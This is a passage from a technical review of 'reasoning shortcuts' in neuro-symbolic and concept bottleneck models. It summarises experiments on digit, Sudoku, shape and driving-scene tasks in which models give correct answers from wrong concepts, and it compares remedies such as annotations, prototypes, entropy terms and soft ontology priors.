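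When Chang and colleagues removed the filled-in cells from the loss, the model solved 0% of the puzzles, even those it had trained on, and its network recognised digits no better than chance. SATNet still solved 97.6% of new puzzles when it received the digits as symbols instead of images. Even with the leaked annotations, 8 of 10 training runs failed completely, and in the other two the network learned to recognise digits before the model solved any puzzles.

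The model had learned the digits from annotations, not from the puzzles. Its failure wasn't a reasoning shortcut, because a model with a shortcut gets its answers right. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) showed in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* that a model can solve the task without annotations. They reached full accuracy without the leak by first training the network on the images alone.

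### Right sums and wrong digits

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested models that did answer correctly. One of their tasks was the digit addition described earlier, in which each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports 49 shortcuts in this task, more than the 35 wrong readings counted earlier.

Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with two other methods that are also given the rule. Semantic Loss penalises a network when its concepts and answers break the rule, but a separate layer predicts the answer. Logic Tensor Networks turn the rule into a formula whose parts have truth values between 0 and 1. All three methods process each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for the sums and then for the digits, averaged over ten runs.

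| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| With reconstruction | 0.80 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.00 |
| With entropy | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.54 |
| With some concept annotations | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.22 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| With annotations and entropy | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
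| With all three | 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.99 |

The reconstruction term rewards concepts that let a second network rebuild the image, and the entropy term rewards a model for using all concept values equally often.

When trained with only the sums as labels, the models misread almost every digit. Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so these errors are systematic, which is consistent with the models swapping the even and odd digits. The pattern is clearest for Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which got nearly all the sums right. DeepProbLog scored lower on the sums, so it also made some ordinary mistakes.

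No single addition solved the problem for any method. Annotations and entropy together worked well for two of the methods but not for Semantic Loss, perhaps because its separate answer layer can get the sums right whatever concepts the model learns.

### Real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labeled for four driving actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. They gave the model traffic rules that connect the concepts to the actions.

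| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Action labels and entropy | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Action labels and concept annotations | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Action labels, annotations and entropy | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Concept annotations only | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without annotations, the model gave the same combination of concepts to every image with certain action labels, so its explanations for those actions contained nothing specific to the individual scene. The model that scored best on actions scored only 0.48 on concepts, so a developer who compared models by their action predictions would have chosen one with poor concepts.

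Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score. Even a model trained directly on the annotations reached only 0.60, so a large part of the error must come from difficult images or bad annotations. Many left-turn images, for example, are annotated as lacking the concepts needed to justify the turn. The drop from about 0.60 to 0.39 is a better measure of what the model lost by learning from actions alone. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are "pervasive in real-world tasks", but one dataset is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

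### A shared set of tests

Few datasets were suitable for such experiments. The bird photographs, for example, have concept annotations but no logical rule connecting the concepts to the species. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a collection of eight tasks with known rules and ways to score the concepts. Three tasks involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, three involve logical patterns, and two involve driving.

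Three of the tasks were new. In MNMath, a model sees several digits and predicts the results of a system of equations. In MNLogic, it sees images of zeros and ones and predicts whether they satisfy a logical formula, which a program can generate at random. SDD-OIA consists of synthetic traffic scenes in which researchers can control which concepts appear together and test models on new combinations. The rule-change test described earlier used these scenes.

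The suite also covers models that are not given a rule, including ordinary concept bottleneck models and black-box networks. Bortolotti and colleagues tested several kinds of model and described learning good concepts as "a far-from-solved problem". But they deliberately chose tasks that provably allow shortcuts, so the poor scores are evidence of what happens when labels are ambiguous, not of how often typical tasks are ambiguous.

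### A comparison with and without ambiguity

As a control, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the sum of two digits, a task without shortcuts. In a second task, models predicted only whether the sum was odd, which leaves many shortcuts. Both tasks used 42,000 training examples covering all 100 pairs of digits, and every model read the digits separately.

Only DeepProbLog received the correct rule. The other models had to learn one, and none received concept annotations:

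- The bottleneck model had an inference layer that could weigh pairs of digit values.
- The self-explaining network had a more flexible inference layer and a reconstruction term.
- Deep Symbolic Learning learned a table with an answer for each pair of values, using fuzzy logic.
- The probabilistic variant did the same with probabilities.
- The BEARS variant added several concept extractors to the probabilistic one.

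The scores below are averages over five runs. The researchers named the learned concepts with the matching step described earlier, so a concept that differed from the correct digit only in name still counted as correct.

| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | Supplied |
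| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| BEARS variant | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Four of the six models recovered the digits with a score above 0.9 on the sum task. Bortolotti and colleagues name the BEARS variant as the only exception, but the self-explaining network also scored only 0.80. On the odd-or-even task, no model reached 0.5 for the concepts, although all scored at least 0.90 for the answers. Both tasks used the same images and number of examples, so the difference comes from the labels.

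The bottleneck model scored 0.90, but its results varied widely between runs, probably because one run failed. A version without the entropy term scored 0.98 for the answers and 0.08 for the concepts, so poor answers don't explain the low concept score.

### What the models had learned instead

The scores for Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant fit one explanation very closely. Suppose a model uses one value for all odd digits and another for all even digits. It then uses 2 of its 10 values, which gives a collapse score of 0.8. Matching names each value after a single digit, such as "7" for the odd ones. If the digits are equally common, the model is right about every 7 but also calls four other digits "7", so for each correct use of the name there are four false ones:

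$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1}{2 \cdot 1 + 4 + 0} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The same holds for the even value, and the other eight digits score 0, so the average over the ten digits is about 0.07. Both models had exactly this concept score and a collapse of 0.80.

The ordinary bottleneck model behaved similarly. In one run that Bortolotti and colleagues show, it reduced the digits to two values and learned the correct exclusive-or rule, answering "odd" when the two readings differed.

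A model that uses two values trains only 4 of the 100 entries in its rule, one for each pair of those values. The test feeds in all ten digits, so most of the rule score in the table depends on entries that the model never uses. A low score, near 0.5, is therefore expected and doesn't mean that the model applies a bad rule to its own concepts.

Some models merged fewer digits. DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.36, so it used six or seven of the ten values on average. The self-explaining network had a collapse of 0.01, so it used nearly all ten, but it still misclassified about half the digits.

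### When the theory isn't enough

The addition task also revealed a problem that counting shortcuts doesn't predict. The bottleneck model's high concept score depended on a small entropy term in its loss. Without that term, the model still scored 0.98 on the sums, but its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and its rule score from 1.00 to 0.37. When Bortolotti and colleagues annotated 20% of the digit pairs for this version, the concept score fell further, to 0.48.

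A possible reason is that the model passed probabilities instead of definite digits to its inference layer. That layer could then have used the exact probabilities to work out the sum, even when the most likely digit was wrong. The theorem that rules out such solutions requires a "peaked" inference layer, a condition that Bortolotti and colleagues show for most but not all of the architectures they tested. Whatever the cause, the bottleneck model did not reliably learn good concepts even though the task had no shortcuts.

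### Scenes with several objects

Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the comparison on Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes. Each scene had two to four objects and belonged to one of three classes. The concepts were each object's shape, colour, material and size, and an object detector separated the objects beforehand.

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Supplied |
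| Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

Some of this failure was unavoidable. The first class requires a large cube and a large cylinder, the second a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the third a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. Six of the eight colours appear in none of these rules, so the labels provided no training signal for telling red from green. An ordinary classification task may well have the same problem, since a developer can easily list concepts that the labels don't depend on.

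On the BDD-OIA driving images, DeepProbLog scored 0.69 for the actions and 0.44 for the concepts, close to the 2023 result. The bottleneck model scored 0.62 for the actions, 0.43 for the concepts, and 0.42 for its rule. Neither model fitted the task well, so these scores reflect ordinary errors as well as shortcuts. The bottleneck model's collapse was only 0.06, and Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that it merged few concepts because it was still far from a good solution.

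### Testing on missing pairs

To see how wrong concepts affect new inputs, Bortolotti and colleagues used the version of the odd-or-even task in which no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. They gave the bottleneck model two kinds of extra supervision. Concept supervision trained the extractor to predict the true digits. Rule supervision trained the inference layer directly on true digits paired with the correct answers.

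| Extra supervision | Labels, seen pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rule, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Rule supervision alone changed nothing for the missing pairs. The correct rule gives the same answer whichever digit comes first, so a model that applied it to definite readings and got "7 and 2" right would also get "2 and 7" right. The bottleneck model evidently applied something other than the correct rule to the values its extractor produced.

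Concept supervision alone was not enough either. The model could recognise the digits, but the training data did not determine the answer for an even digit followed by an odd one. The model performed well on the missing pairs only when it had both kinds of supervision.

Bortolotti and colleagues add that even this model did not learn the intended rule, since its rule score was only 0.69. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and every missing pair has an odd sum. If F1 is an average over both labels, as their appendix describes, a single wrong "even" in a test with only odd sums lowers it to about 0.5.

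### Extra training terms without annotations

In the same experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck model could learn better concepts for the odd-or-even task without more annotations. They added a reconstruction term, an entropy term, or contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. They varied the share of annotated concepts from none to all and kept only the runs with the best label scores.

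More concept annotations improved every score. The reconstruction and entropy terms improved neither the concepts nor the rule, and combining them with contrastive learning didn't help. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, so the model used more of its values, but those values didn't match the true digits any better. The Clevr experiments included only contrastive learning, and the results were similar.

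The entropy result applies to a task with many shortcuts. On addition, the same kind of term raised the concept score from 0.74 to 0.99. Such a term seems to help a model find the correct concepts when the labels already determine them, but it can't add information that the labels lack.

### Newer measurements from 2026

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) revisited the task with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They trained several methods that are given the rule, including their own, MatLP, and then added more sums. The table shows the percentage of digits each method classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

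| Method | Four sums | Plus 0 + 2 | Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

NeurASP and MatLP behaved as the theory predicts. Their 41% accuracy on the four sums roughly matches the share of 0s and 1s in the test images, so each seems to have learned one of the two wrong readings. Adding the sum 0 + 2 leaves only the correct reading, which NeurASP then learned.

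Takemura and Inoue's results don't support their claim that the other methods struggle to escape their initial shortcuts. A model that reads fewer than 41% of the digits correctly can't fit even the original four sums, so it has failed to learn the task. A model would score 19.1% by reading every image as 0. DeepProbLog's 0.2% also conflicts with the 43% that van Krieken and colleagues measured on the same sums, which suggests that the set-ups differed.

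Their other experiment comes closer to ordinary partial annotation. The models received labels for every digit except 6, along with a rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 is, by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Semantic Loss recognised none of the sixes, yet they satisfied the rule on 94% to 100% of them by not recognising the upside-down image as a 9. MatLP recognised 92% of the sixes, and another method, DeepStochLog, recognised 98%. On a second set of handwritten digits, these two fell to 42% and 57%.

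### How far the results reach

These experiments show that trained models learn wrong concepts while giving right answers, and do so repeatedly when the labels are ambiguous. They provide much less evidence about how common the problem is. Researchers can score concepts only where they know the true ones, so most of the tasks are small and artificial, and many were designed to contain shortcuts. The real images all come from one driving dataset, on which no model predicted the actions especially well.

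Bortolotti and colleagues also deliberately left out annotations from pretrained models in their 2025 experiments, even though many recent bottleneck models rely on such annotations. A concept score of 0.09 for a model trained without annotations therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model trained with partial or machine-made ones. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, and none of these experiments provides an estimate for deployed systems.

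## Which changes to training help?

The most direct remedy is concept annotation. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that, in the worst case, a model needs annotated examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the annotated combinations and still get the others wrong.

The exclusive-or of two bits shows how this happens. Suppose one network reads both bits together and trains on all four combinations. The table counts the solutions, including the correct one, that fit every task label and annotation.

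| Annotated combinations | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 168 |
| 00 | 8 | 42 |
| 00 and 01 | 4 | 14 |
| 00, 01 and 10 | 2 | 3 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

With three combinations annotated, the network can still read 11 as 00, because both give the answer 0. Thousands of extra annotations for 00 would not change any of these counts. With the driving rule fixed, the label "go" already determines an image's concepts, because only images with neither a pedestrian nor a red light have that label. Annotations can therefore rule out wrong concept maps only on the "stop" images.

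Real networks seldom treat combinations as unrelated. A network that has learned to detect pedestrians in annotated scenes will probably detect many of them elsewhere, so the worst case is pessimistic. A developer can also build in this transfer by using the same network to process each object separately. In the exclusive-or task, a single annotated 0 then rules out the interpretation that swaps 0 and 1.

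### Partial annotation of medical images

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested partial annotation on HyperCBM, a bottleneck model with a learned inference layer. Like the semi-supervised method from 2024, HyperCBM takes provisional concept labels for each unannotated image from similar annotated ones. It averages their annotations, with more weight on the closest images, and trains the extractor towards that average. It also groups concepts with similar internal representations, so that evidence for one can inform the others.

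The three datasets are 671 ultrasound scans of the placenta with 45 concepts, 254 breast ultrasound images with 7, and 3,205 skin images with 22. The table gives concept accuracy, then the AUC, both as percentages. The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Share of images annotated | Placenta | Breast | Skin |
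|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.2 / 52.7 | 64.3 / 53.8 | 86.1 / 50.5 |
| 10% | 81.6 / 64.4 | 72.5 / 56.7 | 88.3 / 54.6 |
| 40% | 84.2 / 68.2 | 76.3 / 61.9 | 89.9 / 60.1 |
| 80% | 85.6 / 71.9 | 76.1 / 57.5 | 90.1 / 60.7 |
| 100% | 84.9 / 71.5 | 78.9 / 64.1 | 90.4 / 62.3 |

Accuracy overstates the quality of the concepts. With 1% of the skin images annotated, the model was 86% accurate but ranked images no better than chance. Its accuracy was presumably high because most concepts are absent from most images. Annotating 40% of the images gave most of the benefit of full annotation, but even with full annotation the AUC was only between 62% and 72%. More annotations alone would therefore not have produced reliable concepts on these small datasets.

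With 40% of the placenta scans annotated, HyperCBM graded 79% of the scans correctly, about the same as an ordinary network without concepts. Its concept predictions were weaker, with an AUC of only 68%.

Provisional labels help only if images to which the network assigns similar features also share concepts. With 10% of the placenta scans annotated, the semi-supervised method from 2024 had a concept AUC of 56%, compared with 58% for an ordinary bottleneck model and 64% for HyperCBM. Yang and colleagues attribute the 2024 method's low score to its image features, which came from a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

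### One labelled example per concept value

Prototype methods can work with far fewer annotations. The extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which one can picture as a point in space. For each concept value, training averages the embeddings of the labelled examples, and this average is the value's prototype. If z is the embedding of a new image and μ<sub>c</sub> is the prototype of value c, the model's probability for that value is

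$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert z - \mu_c\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2\big)}$$

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "8", and all other prototypes are far away, the model gives "3" a probability of about 0.88.

*Right for the Right Reasons* adds such prototypes to neuro-symbolic predictors with a fixed rule. The network still trains on the task labels, but the labelled examples now constrain what each concept can mean. To classify every 2 as a 3, the network would have to place most images of a 2 near the labelled 3 and away from the labelled 2, even though they look much more like the labelled 2.

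A flexible network could still do this, so the proof has to assume that the images of each concept value form a separate cluster, and that each cluster is closest to a different prototype. One labelled example is then enough to label its whole cluster, and the number of shortcuts falls to what it would be if every example of that value were annotated. Much of this result depends on the assumption, which rules out merged values from the start and leaves only the question of which name belongs to which cluster.

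The same work derives how the rule's loss moves an embedding. The pull towards each prototype depends on that prototype's current probability, so distant prototypes have little effect. An ordinary softmax classifier has the same property, but it uses learned weights in place of prototypes. Under this rule, training recomputes the prototypes from the labelled examples, so the meaning of "3" can't drift away from the labelled 3.

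The experiments compared using labelled images to pretrain an ordinary extractor with using the same images to form prototypes. In the digit task, each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones, and the model had one labelled image per digit. The pretrained extractors also received more than 150 altered copies of the labelled digits and shapes. The scores are F1 scores for the concepts.

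| Task and method | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Digits, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Shapes and colours, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Real driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the digits, the labels helped much more when used with prototypes. On the artificial shapes, almost any way of using the labels was enough. On the driving scenes, 126 images annotated with all 21 concepts raised the score only to 0.16, and the standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.15 make that gain uncertain. One likely reason for the low score is that a dashcam image contains many concepts at once, so images with a pedestrian, for example, may not form their own cluster.

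Adding more unlabelled driving images made an ordinary model's concepts worse, even though it received the same annotated images as the prototype model. The prototype model stayed stable, but it depended on having an example of every value. On the shapes and colours, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

A second group, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), got less consistent results with the same approach in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Their models, trained using Semantic Loss with prototypes, identified 85% of the digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 17 points over ten runs, compared with 98% and 1 point in the original experiment. They attribute the spread to runs in which the model still learned a shortcut, so one labelled image per digit evidently doesn't guarantee correct concepts.

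### Searching through the possible explanations

Galván-López and colleagues propose Soft-PNet, which keeps the prototypes but replaces the rule's loss with a search. It also assumes a fixed rule, and works as follows:

1. Before training, a program lists concept combinations that satisfy the rule.
2. For each training example, the model picks several combinations that give the correct label and that its prototypes consider likely.
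3. It repeatedly proposes other valid combinations, and tends to accept those that fit the prototypes better.
4. It averages the current candidates, weighted by how well they fit, and trains the extractor towards that average.

For two digits that sum to 10, the candidates might include 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 1 + 9. All three satisfy the rule, and the labelled images indicate which one looks right.

The second task was to decide whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board made of digit images is valid. Swapping digits consistently across a board doesn't change whether it is valid, so 4! = 24 ways to match the images to digits fit the validity labels until someone labels an example of each digit. The table gives concept accuracy in per cent.

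| Method | Same-parity digits | Sudoku | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without prototypes | 27.3 | 31.8 | Not applicable |
| Semantic Loss with prototypes | 85.4 | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 98.6 | 90.3 |

The search without prototypes still classified 76% of the boards correctly. Soft-PNet outperformed the earlier prototype method only on the digits, and the size of that gain is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. It trained faster on all three tasks, taking half as long on Sudoku and about 15% less time on the other two.

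In Galván-López and colleagues' Sudoku test, removing the prototype anchor lowered digit accuracy from 99% to 90%, while keeping the anchor but allowing only one candidate per example lowered it to 73%. The F1 score for the boards also fell further with only one candidate. These results don't support their description of the prototypes as the component whose removal does the most damage.

### Prototypes that people can inspect

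*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to let a person check what the concepts mean. Its model learns its inference layer and needs concept labels throughout training, so it does not save annotation.

The model splits an image into parts, such as a face's hair and mouth. It matches each part to one of its learned prototypes and assigns that prototype's concepts to the part. A table shows every prototype as a picture beside its list of concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like the first picture or the second". Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest real image part so the pictures are realistic.

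A person who finds a blue object listed as red can correct that entry, delete the prototype or add a new one, and the change affects every image that matches the prototype. Colamonaco and colleagues report that the model predicts about as well as other bottleneck models. The pictures don't completely determine a concept's meaning, because it still depends on how a neural network measures similarity between image parts.

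### Training terms that need no annotations

Other methods add a loss term that favours some concept maps over others, without requiring labels for the true concepts. The earlier task with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 shows what such a term can do. Both wrong readings below fit these sums.

| Digit in the image | Correct reading | Merged reading | One-to-one wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
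| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A reconstruction term penalises the merged reading because the decoder, the network that rebuilds the image, receives a 4 for images of both 2 and 5 and so can't reliably draw the right one. Under the one-to-one reading, the names are wrong but each still stands for a single digit, so the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4, a 3 whenever it receives a 1, and so on. Of the 60 readings that fit the two sums, perfect reconstruction would rule out the 24 that merge digits, leaving the correct reading and 35 wrong ones.

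The entropy term, which favours equal use of all values, also penalises the merged reading. If the four digits are equally common, that reading uses the value 4 half the time and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Both one-to-one readings in the table have 2 bits, so the term gives the correct one no advantage over the wrong one. The term can also do harm when the true values are unevenly distributed. If pedestrians appear in 5% of images, it pushes the model to report them more often.

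Contrastive learning trains a model to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image and differently to different images. It therefore discourages the model from merging concepts, but it doesn't determine which name belongs to which concept. The alterations must also preserve the concept, so they can't include turning a 6 upside down, which makes it a 9. Marconato and colleagues note that neither entropy nor contrastive terms have been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts.

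Smoothing limits how confident the model can be in any concept value. Suppose that in the exclusive-or task a network reads each bit separately and can't give any value a probability above 0.9. For the bits 1 and 0, the correct reading gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The flipped reading also gives 0.82, so smoothing makes both readings less certain without favouring either.

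Yang, Wei and colleagues showed in 2024 that smoothing can reduce the concept error, but only on their measure, −log p(g | x). When the model's probabilities are limited to 0.9, it gives the true value of a misread bit a probability of at least 0.1, which caps the error for that bit at about 2.3. The measured error can therefore fall while the model's most likely reading is as wrong as before.

### What the terms achieve in training

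The same-parity digit task lets us compare these predictions with trained models. Its even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and its odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, all in both orders. Choosing a reading for one even digit determines the readings of the other even digits, and the same holds for the odd digits. Each group has six possible readings, so 36 combinations fit.

The table's middle column gives the number of readings that would remain if training satisfied every added term as well as possible. The last three columns give the concept F1 scores from *Right for the Right Reasons* for DeepProbLog (DPL), Semantic Loss (SL) and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN).

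| Added to the sums | Readings left in theory | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Annotations for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 1 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and annotations | 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
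| All three | 1 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| One labelled image per digit, as prototypes | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In theory, annotating the 4s and 9s should be enough to determine the other digits. The 4 determines 6 and 8 through their sums with it, and these determine 0 and 2. The 9 does the same for the odd digits. Yet DeepProbLog scored 0.01. Learning only the two annotated digits would give a score of about 0.2, so it can't have learned even those.

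DeepProbLog's collapse score helps to explain this. With reconstruction, entropy or annotations alone, collapse was 0.70, so the model used only three of the ten values. Exactly two of the 36 readings use three values, either 2, 4 and 6 or 3, 5 and 7, and the model had probably settled on one of these. Neither reads any digit correctly. The earlier near-zero scores seemed to suggest that the model had exchanged the even and odd digits, but that would use all ten values.

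Reconstruction should have penalised this merging but evidently did not prevent it. Either training got stuck, or the decoder obtained the missing information in some other way. As in the 2023 tests, the entropy term and the annotations complemented each other, except with Semantic Loss. The entropy term discourages the merged readings, which leaves the correct reading and the one that swaps even and odd digits. The annotations then distinguish between these two.

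Some of these changes conflict. Annotations train the model to be certain of the recorded value, and reconstruction trains it to put as much information as possible into the concepts, but smoothing limits both. If smoothing caps the probability at 0.9, for example, the usual loss on an annotated concept can't fall below −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, even if the model recognises the concept perfectly. Marconato and colleagues add that every extra loss term brings another weight to tune and can make training harder.

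### Adding knowledge about the concepts

A developer can also supply facts about how concepts relate. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving rule the constraint that a light can't be red and green at once. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would violate this constraint when a pedestrian appears beside a green light. This works only if the extractor recognises green lights, because one that never reports them also satisfies the constraint.

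Such statements can be wrong or have exceptions. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore let them make a combination less likely without forbidding it. An ontology is a set of statements about how concepts relate. Each combination c gets a weight w(c), which shrinks with every statement it violates, and the probability of an answer becomes

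$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{c \text{ leads to } y} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}, \qquad w(c) = \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big)$$

Here v<sub>j</sub>(c) measures how far c violates statement j, λ<sub>j</sub> is that statement's importance, and β sets the overall strength of the statements. The weights can steer the model while it is still uncertain, but once it gives one combination a probability of 1, that combination's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A fully confident shortcut therefore still gets a perfect score, as Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge.

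On real driving scenes with six concepts and a fixed rule, the proposed method reached a concept F1 of 0.36 without concept labels. Other methods trained only on task labels reached 0.28 to 0.33, and a model with full annotations reached 0.46. Accuracy on the driving decision was about 77% for all of them.

The gain was larger on digit addition, where the score rose from between 0.21 and 0.27 to 0.50, but it depended on one unusually helpful statement in the ontology. The sum doesn't show which digit is on the left, and this statement supplied an ordering that the test data had been built to follow. Without it, the score was 0.26. Having a single network read each digit separately removes the same ambiguity without an ontology.

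Concept quality declined gradually as Song and Hoehndorf randomly deleted more of the soft statements, but a false statement that favoured a particular shortcut pushed the model towards that shortcut. False statements can do more damage when they are imposed as strict constraints, because a single one can rule out the true concepts altogether.

### Changing how the rule guides the extractor

Differentiable logic programming changes how errors under a fixed rule reach the extractor. MatLP, which Takemura and Inoue tested on four digit sums, uses matrices to record which concept values each rule mentions. If two conditions have truth values a and b, MatLP gives "both hold" the value max(0, a + b − 1), whereas many other systems use the product ab.

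The difference may explain MatLP's success in the test with unlabelled sixes. The rule there forbids an image that looks like a 9 upside down but isn't a 6 the right way up. Let p₉ be the probability of a 9 for the turned image and p₆ the probability of a 6 for the original. The two measures of violation are

$$\text{MatLP: } \max(0,\, p_9 - p_6) \qquad\qquad \text{product: } p_9\,(1 - p_6)$$

Suppose p₉ is 0.3 and p₆ is 0.1. Under MatLP, raising p₆ slightly helps as much as lowering p₉ by the same amount. With the product, lowering p₉ helps three times as much as raising p₆, so training tends to suppress the 9 instead of learning the 6. Both measures reach zero if the model never reports a 9, so MatLP weakens the push toward this shortcut but doesn't rule it out.

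The advantage was also less general than the first test suggested. When Takemura and Inoue hid the labels for 9 instead of 6, MatLP recognised 66% of the nines, compared with 92% of the sixes in the first test. DeepStochLog, which doesn't use these matrices, recognised 96% of the nines.

The results on the four sums are harder to interpret. Adding 0 + 2 rules out every incorrect reading of the digits, yet MatLP needed two more sums before it read nearly all the digits correctly, so its later gains must come from easier training. NeurASP succeeded with 0 + 2 when its program listed the digit pairs for each sum, but accuracy stayed at 41% when the program stated addition as a general formula, so its success also depended on more than the labels.

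The rules that Takemura and Inoue print for MatLP also go beyond addition, requiring the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3 whenever the sum is 5. This amounts to annotating the digits, and a model that classifies a 2 as a 3 would violate it. MatLP's 41% on the original sums therefore can't come from a shortcut that satisfies the printed rules, and the experiment may have used looser rules.

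### Costs and guarantees

The guarantees in this table apply to a fixed rule.

| Method | Main cost | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Concept annotations | Labelling, possibly of every combination | Correct concepts if every combination is covered |
| Prototypes | At least one representative example per value | The same as full annotation, if the values form separate clusters |
| Reconstruction | A decoder, which is hard to train on real scenes | No merged values, if reconstruction is perfect |
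| Entropy | Very little | Nothing about the number of shortcuts |
| Contrastive learning | Alterations that preserve the concepts | Nothing about the number of shortcuts |
| Smoothing | Less certain answers | No fully confident shortcuts, but mixtures of them remain |
| Soft ontology prior | Reliable expert statements | Limited harm from small errors in the statements |

Several of these drawbacks are worse with real images. To rebuild a street scene, for example, a decoder would need the position of each object and the appearance of the background, which a list of yes-or-no concepts doesn't contain. Marconato and colleagues suggest spending annotations on the concepts that matter most, such as pedestrians and red lights, and accepting some confusion among those that never need different treatment. Where objects look distinct, labelling an example of each value also seems a sensible first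 step, since it produced the largest gains for the least labelling.

### When the model also learns its rule

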